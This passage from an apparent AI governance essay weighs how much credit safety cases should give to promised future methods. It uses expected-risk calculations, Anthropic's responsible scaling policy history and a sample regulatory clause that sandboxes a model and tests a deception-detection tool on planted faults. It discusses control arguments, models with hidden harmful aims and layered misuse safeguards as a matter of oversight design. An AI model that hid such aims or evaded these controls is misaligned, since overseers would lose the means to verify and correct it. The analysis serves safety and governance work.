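A simple model turns a speed-up into a probability. Suppose that in any short period the method has the same chance of arriving, whatever has happened before. If λ is the rate of arrival per year, the chance that it arrives within t years is

1 − exp(−λt).

With the 20 per cent from the invented record and a deadline two years away, λ is about 0.112. If research runs five times faster, λ becomes 0.558, and the chance rises to 1 − exp(−1.116), or about 67 per cent. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI currently makes general AI progress at one company 1.7 times faster. That speed-up would raise the chance to only 32 per cent, and nobody has shown that safety research at the company has accelerated as much.

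The systems to be checked will advance as well. If they become harder to verify, the same research speed covers less of the distance. Dividing λ by the growth in the amount of work gives these chances of arrival within two years:

| Research speed | Same amount of work | Twice the work | Five times the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 20% | 11% | 4% |
| 1.7 times faster | 32% | 17% | 7% |
| 5 times faster | 67% | 43% | 20% |

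The model also assumes that the method will arrive eventually if people work long enough. Some methods may be impossible, or may need a specification that nobody can write. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the method is possible. The original 20 per cent estimate then implies a 40 per cent chance that it arrives within two years if it is possible. Research at five times the speed raises that 40 per cent to 92 per cent but does not change the chance that the method is possible, so the overall chance is 46 per cent instead of 67 per cent.

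Some parts of the work, such as negotiating a standard or running a long trial with people, may not speed up at all. If half the work does not speed up and AI does the other half five times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.7 times as fast, and the chance that the method arrives on time is about 31 per cent.

Faster research can also bring the deadline forward. The developer in the example has two years because the dangerous system is expected to be ready by then. If AI also makes building that system five times faster, it will be ready in less than five months, and the chance that the method arrives first will return to 20 per cent.

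## How much weight to give the promise

Even if a method is unlikely to arrive on time, whether a developer may go ahead also depends on how dangerous the system would be without it and on what the developer will do if it never comes.

### Remove the method first

The reviewer starts by crossing out every step in the safety argument that needs a method nobody has yet. If the conclusion still follows from the remaining steps, the promised method would only add support, and its arrival date doesn't matter. The argument for the warehouse cart fails this check because its conclusion depends on the step about dust, which is one of those crossed out.

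A developer can sometimes repair the argument without waiting for the promised method. The manufacturer could limit the cart to a slow crawl and fit a bumper that cuts the motor on contact. It would then claim that the cart cannot seriously injure anyone, which engineers can test today. Similarly, an AI developer who cannot yet show that a model is trustworthy may still be able to make what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, by cutting the model off from anything it could damage. These repairs can make the cart slower or the model less useful, so developers have a reason to cite the future method instead.

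### The expected risk

If the argument fails without the method, the reviewer needs three numbers. The first two are r₀, the risk of serious harm if the system goes into use without the method, and r₁, the risk if the method arrives on time and works. The last is p, the chance that it arrives on time, which the reviewer can estimate from past promises. The expected risk is

p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₀.

Suppose the heavy version of the cart has a 5 per cent chance of killing someone during five years of service if it ships without the proof about dust, and a 0.5 per cent chance if it ships with the proof. (The risks in this section are invented.) If the proof tool has a 20 per cent chance of being ready, the expected risk is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 5, or 4.1 per cent. The promised tool therefore lowers the expected risk by only 0.9 percentage points.

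If the regulator's limit is 1 per cent, p must be at least (5 − 1)/(5 − 0.5), or about 89 per cent. The record of past promises gave an estimate of 14 per cent for methods good enough to support a safety claim, and the most generous scoring raised it only to 38 per cent. A developer who claims 89 per cent for an unsolved problem therefore needs strong evidence that this case is different. If the tool would reduce the risk only to 2 per cent, even a p of 100 per cent would not meet the limit.

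The risk without the method can be harder to estimate than p. The manufacturer can look up how often similar carts hit people, but Anthropic's tests could not establish whether the biological risk from its models was low or high. The reviewer can then calculate the expected risk at both ends of the plausible range. If r₀ is between 1 and 20 per cent, the expected risk in the example is between 0.9 and 16.1 per cent. Because the burden of proof is on the developer, this range does not meet a 1 per cent limit.

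#### If the developer can undo the decision

Suppose the cart's 5 per cent risk is spread evenly over its five years of service, and the manufacturer will recall every cart after one year if the tool still hasn't arrived. The risk without the tool is then 1 per cent, and the expected risk is 0.9 per cent, just within the limit.

This works only if the harm builds up gradually and the recall succeeds. If half the danger comes in the first year, while warehouse staff are getting used to the carts, the expected risk is 2.1 per cent. An AI company also cannot recall model weights once they are published or stolen.

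#### If several promises fail together

Developers often have more than one method in mind. Suppose a company hopes to detect deception in a model with any one of three methods, each with a 20 per cent chance of arriving on time. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one arrives on time is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. With the cart's risk figures, the expected risk would then fall to 2.8 per cent. But if all three methods depend on somebody defining deception first, they may succeed or fail together, in which case the chance remains 20 per cent and the expected risk 4.1 per cent.

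An argument that needs all three methods is much weaker. The chance of getting all three is 0.8 per cent if they succeed or fail independently, and at most 20 per cent if they don't.

#### If the method arrives in a narrower form

Most of the methods that reached systems in real use were narrower than promised. Suppose the proof tool has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in full, a 40 per cent chance of covering only faint dust, and a 40 per cent chance of not arriving. If the narrower tool reduces the risk to 3 per cent, the expected risk is 0.1 + 1.2 + 2.0, or 3.3 per cent. A reviewer who treated the narrower tool as equivalent to the full one would get 2.3 per cent.

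A narrower tool can even increase the risk. If the manufacturer lets the cart drive faster because the proof about faint dust is reassuring, the risk could rise above the original 5 per cent.

### Recording the gap

Buhl and colleagues note that safety cases often inform yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to build, deploy, buy or license a system. The main claim in a safety case is usually yes-or-no too, so readers may not be able to tell from a claim such as "the system does not pose unacceptable risk" that a method is missing.

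*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how to assign a level of confidence to a safety claim. It analyses a small part of an argument that a model would not help cybercriminals. That part has seven components, all of which must hold. Being 95 per cent confident in the conclusion requires 99.3 per cent confidence in every component, because seven doubts of 0.7 per cent add up to 4.9 per cent.

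If one of the seven components is a method with a 20 per cent chance of arriving, confidence in the conclusion cannot exceed 20 per cent, however good the other six are. Barrett and colleagues point out that an argument with several independent routes to the same conclusion might support higher confidence. They also doubt that developers can reach 99.3 per cent confidence in components that depend on uncertain future events.

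Their method treats each doubt as a "defeater", a specific reason why part of the argument might be wrong. A missing method should have its own entry. For the cart, the entry would list the missing proof, the level of delivery it must reach, the chance that it will be ready before the cart ships, and the risk with and without it. It should also name whoever estimated that chance, because the manufacturer may think it is 80 per cent.

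Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers decide which doubts to tackle first by considering how much each one lowers confidence, whether it breaks the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve. A doubt about a missing method can break the argument but take years to resolve, so a team with a launch date might be tempted to leave it until last. Barrett and colleagues therefore want outside challengers whose explicit job is to find flaws.

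Researchers have also tried replacing human experts with a panel of language models that estimate probabilities. Other people can repeat the exercise and read the models' reasoning, which they can't do with a private hunch. But similar models may make the same mistake, so getting the same estimate again doesn't show that it is correct.

### Four views on crediting future methods

People who disagree about promised methods are often disagreeing about which part of the expected-risk calculation to change.

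#### No credit

On the strictest view, p is zero. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies' safety plans, wrote after Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy that he had never had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in it. A commenter reasonably asked where Yudkowsky had said beforehand that the policy was empty.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes a different test, which is to consider what conditions people would have set in 2020 for pausing AI development. It suggests that signs of deception or misalignment would have been among them. It argues that companies should pause because models have since met or nearly met all the listed conditions and nobody knows which safeguards would be adequate. This test guards against moving the danger line whenever a model reaches it. But anyone who writes the conditions now already knows which ones models have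 met, and that could bias the choice.

The best reasons to give a promise no credit are that reviewers can inspect evidence but not hopes, and that credit rewards whoever makes the boldest forecast. Giving no credit is also nearly right for hard, unsolved problems. In the cart example, ignoring the promise raises the expected risk only from 4.1 to 5 per cent. The rule works less well for a tool that is almost finished, and it treats a developer who will stop if the method is late the same as one who will carry on regardless.

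#### Credit only with a commitment to stop

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on if-then commitments in 2023, explained them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The developer commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delaying the model if they are not.

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. A company would release the model only if determined users reliably failed to get such help from it, and should not even keep the model unless terrorists were very unlikely to steal the weights. Because tests are imprecise, the company can leave a margin by acting when a model gets near the capability, before it clearly has it.

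People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can accept the same commitment, because it costs little until a model gets close. It also makes the forecast about research much less important. Let k be the chance that the company really does stop when the method is missing. If a system that stays out of use does no harm, the expected risk is

p·r₁ + (1 − p)(1 − k)·r₀.

With the cart's figures, the expected risk is 0.1 per cent if the company is certain to stop and 2.1 per cent if there is only a 50 per cent chance that it stops. That chance, k, has to be at least 78 per cent to meet the 1 per cent limit. The reviewer now has to predict how a company will behave under pressure instead of predicting a scientific result.

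Anthropic's 2023 policy was the best-known commitment of this kind, and Karnofsky, who joined the company in 2025, led its replacement. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he credits the old policy with getting many departments to work together on making the models harder to jailbreak. A commitment can therefore raise p as well as limit the damage if the method is late. But he thinks commitments motivate this kind of work only when the targets are both ambitious and achievable. The safeguards for the higher levels seemed so far out of reach that staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make small improvements and hope for more time.

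The commitment also affected how people assessed the models. If they had found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down. Karnofsky writes that there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he does not think the company made unreasonable judgements. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the same incentive and notes that it could give a misleading picture of the risk.

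In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, critics objected that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. One reported that Anthropic employees had more than a dozen times described the policy as binding the company to the mast. Karnofsky replied that his writing on these commitments had always relied on government action. His 2024 paper does warn that voluntary commitments alone are unlikely to keep risks low.

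That paper also sketched a timeline on which regulators might be ready in about two years to write rules based on tested commitments. According to Anthropic, California, New York and the EU have since begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks. But Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that no one had come close to a law requiring companies to pause in certain circumstances. The case for voluntary if-then commitments therefore also depended on regulation that had not arrived.

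#### Partial credit among several safeguards

Another view is that developers should reduce r₀ with safeguards that work now, so that less depends on the promise. Anthropic planned four layers of protection against misuse in 2024:

- access controls that adjust the safeguards to the user
- classifiers that filter requests and answers immediately
- slower monitoring that examines answers in more depth
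- a procedure for finding and fixing new jailbreaks

If each of four layers missed 20 per cent of attacks and their failures were unrelated, 0.16 per cent of attacks would get past all of them. Without the promised layer, 0.8 per cent would. If that layer had a 20 per cent chance of arriving on time, the expected share would be 0.67 per cent. A developer who can tolerate 1 per cent could mention the promised layer without depending on it, because the other three would already meet that limit.

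But several layers can all miss the same danger. Anthropic designed these four to stop people from misusing a model, so they would do little about a model with harmful aims of its own. If the promised method is the only one that covers a particular danger, extra layers against other dangers do not make up for its absence.

*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a Federation of American Scientists memo for US policymakers, suggests that government buyers count the possible weaknesses of an uninterpretable AI system as part of its cost. Suppliers would then get credit for what their tools can do today. The memo concedes that ranking systems this way is still hard.

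#### The cost of waiting

Anthropic argued in 2026 that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

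Whether this justifies a release depends on what customers and rivals would do otherwise. Suppose a rival offers a cart with a risk of 6 per cent. If every warehouse that cannot get the manufacturer's cart buys the rival's, releasing a cart with a 4.1 per cent risk makes warehouses safer. If only half of them would, waiting is better because it reduces the average risk across all of them to 3 per cent. Releasing the cart is safer only if more than about 68 per cent would buy the rival's. A developer who makes this argument should therefore give the reviewer evidence of how risky its rivals' products are and how many customers would buy them, not just evidence that rivals exist.

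In 2023 Anthropic rejected a version of this reasoning because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". It wrote in a footnote that catastrophic risks from other companies' models would not make such risks acceptable in its own. Its pause on general releases in November 2026 shows that a leading company can still hold back while its rivals continue.

METR's original proposal for these policies allowed a company to continue if the risk from its rivals was unacceptably high, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky now calls that wording too optimistic about what tests can establish. He expects companies to spend a long time in a "grey zone" where they cannot show that the risk is low or persuade others that it is high, so such an announcement might not alarm anyone.

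The behaviour of rivals can be a reason to accept a risk, but it doesn't make a missing method more likely to arrive. A developer who relies on this argument should state the 4.1 per cent openly and explain why the alternative is worse. Where the harm would be irreversible, a promise about an unsolved problem deserves substantial weight only if the developer will stop if the method doesn't arrive, and somebody else can force it to stop.

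### Conditions a regulator or board could write

The sample clause below is for a company that wants to use a model, here called Model M, for its own research before it has a reliable tool for detecting hidden harmful aims.

> The company may use Model M for internal research on these conditions. Starting today, Model M works in a sandbox without internet access, and a person must approve anything that leaves the sandbox. The company's detection tool must pass a test by 31 December 2027. The regulator chooses an assessor who has no financial interest in the company and who alone decides whether the tool has passed. The assessor plants a harmful fault in each of 29 copies of Model M and makes a harmless alteration to each of 29 others. The company does not know which are which. The tool passes if it identifies all 29 faults and raises no alarm about the other copies. The company has two attempts,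 each with new copies. If the tool has not passed by the deadline, the company stops using Model M within seven days. Only the regulator may change these conditions, and it must publish the old wording, the new wording and its reasons at least 30 days before a change takes effect.

The test uses 29 planted faults because a tool that finds only 90 per cent of such faults has a 0.9²⁹ chance, just under 5 per cent, of finding them all. It includes harmless copies because a tool that always raised an alarm would otherwise pass. Attempts are limited because, with 15, the 90 per cent tool would be more likely than not to find all 29 faults in at least one attempt. With two, its chance is about 9 per cent. Accidental faults may be harder to find than planted ones, so a cautious regulator would relax the sandbox rules in stages even after a pass.

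The clause needs a date by which somebody must decide again whether the sandbox is enough. The sandbox is already in place, but one that contains today's model may not contain it once the company gives the model better tools.

Zvi Mowshowitz complained that, under its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises a good argument and then decides what counts as one. The assessor's independence answers that complaint. Anthropic already has sensible criteria for the outside reviewers of its risk reports. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and their income should not depend entirely on working with AI developers like Anthropic.

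### Checking the clause against a promise that changed

Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause is a useful test case because the company later rewrote it.

| Part of the clause | Anthropic's policy in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Test | Written for ASL-3, but not for ASL-4 |
| Date | No calendar date; ASL-4 tests due before the company first trained an ASL-3 model |
| Judge | Anthropic |
| Miss | Pause training or delay release |
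| Fallback | Continue with models that the existing safeguards covered |
| Changes | Public, but Anthropic could make them itself |

The policy made strong commitments about what would happen after a miss, but the 2026 rewrite removed most of them. Under the sample clause, Anthropic would have had to persuade a regulator that its rivals' behaviour justified the change, and it might have succeeded. Karnofsky argues that rigid commitments can tie a company to measures that turn out to be bad for safety, and the clause allows changes for that reason. But anyone relying on the pause would have had at least 30 days' warning before it ended.

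A smaller revision shows why the wording of the test needs the same protection. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote to its security standard. The only insiders the standard had excluded from the threats it covered were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic recorded the change publicly and called it minor. Karnofsky later wrote that people had disagreed about what the standard required, and that stopping skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. That may be true, but the same citation of the standard in a safety case would have meant less protection on 14 May than on 13 May.

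The clause would not bind a rival in a country whose government has no such rule. It also depends on a regulator having the power to impose it, which few regulators of frontier AI have. A company board could adopt most of it voluntarily, but would have to give someone else control over changes. At Anthropic, the board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Giving the trust a veto would bring the policy closer to the clause.

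In the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic promises a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether the results were safe. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations its specific commitments do not cover. No assessor could find that Anthropic had broken this promise to consider pausing, so a safety case should give it no weight.
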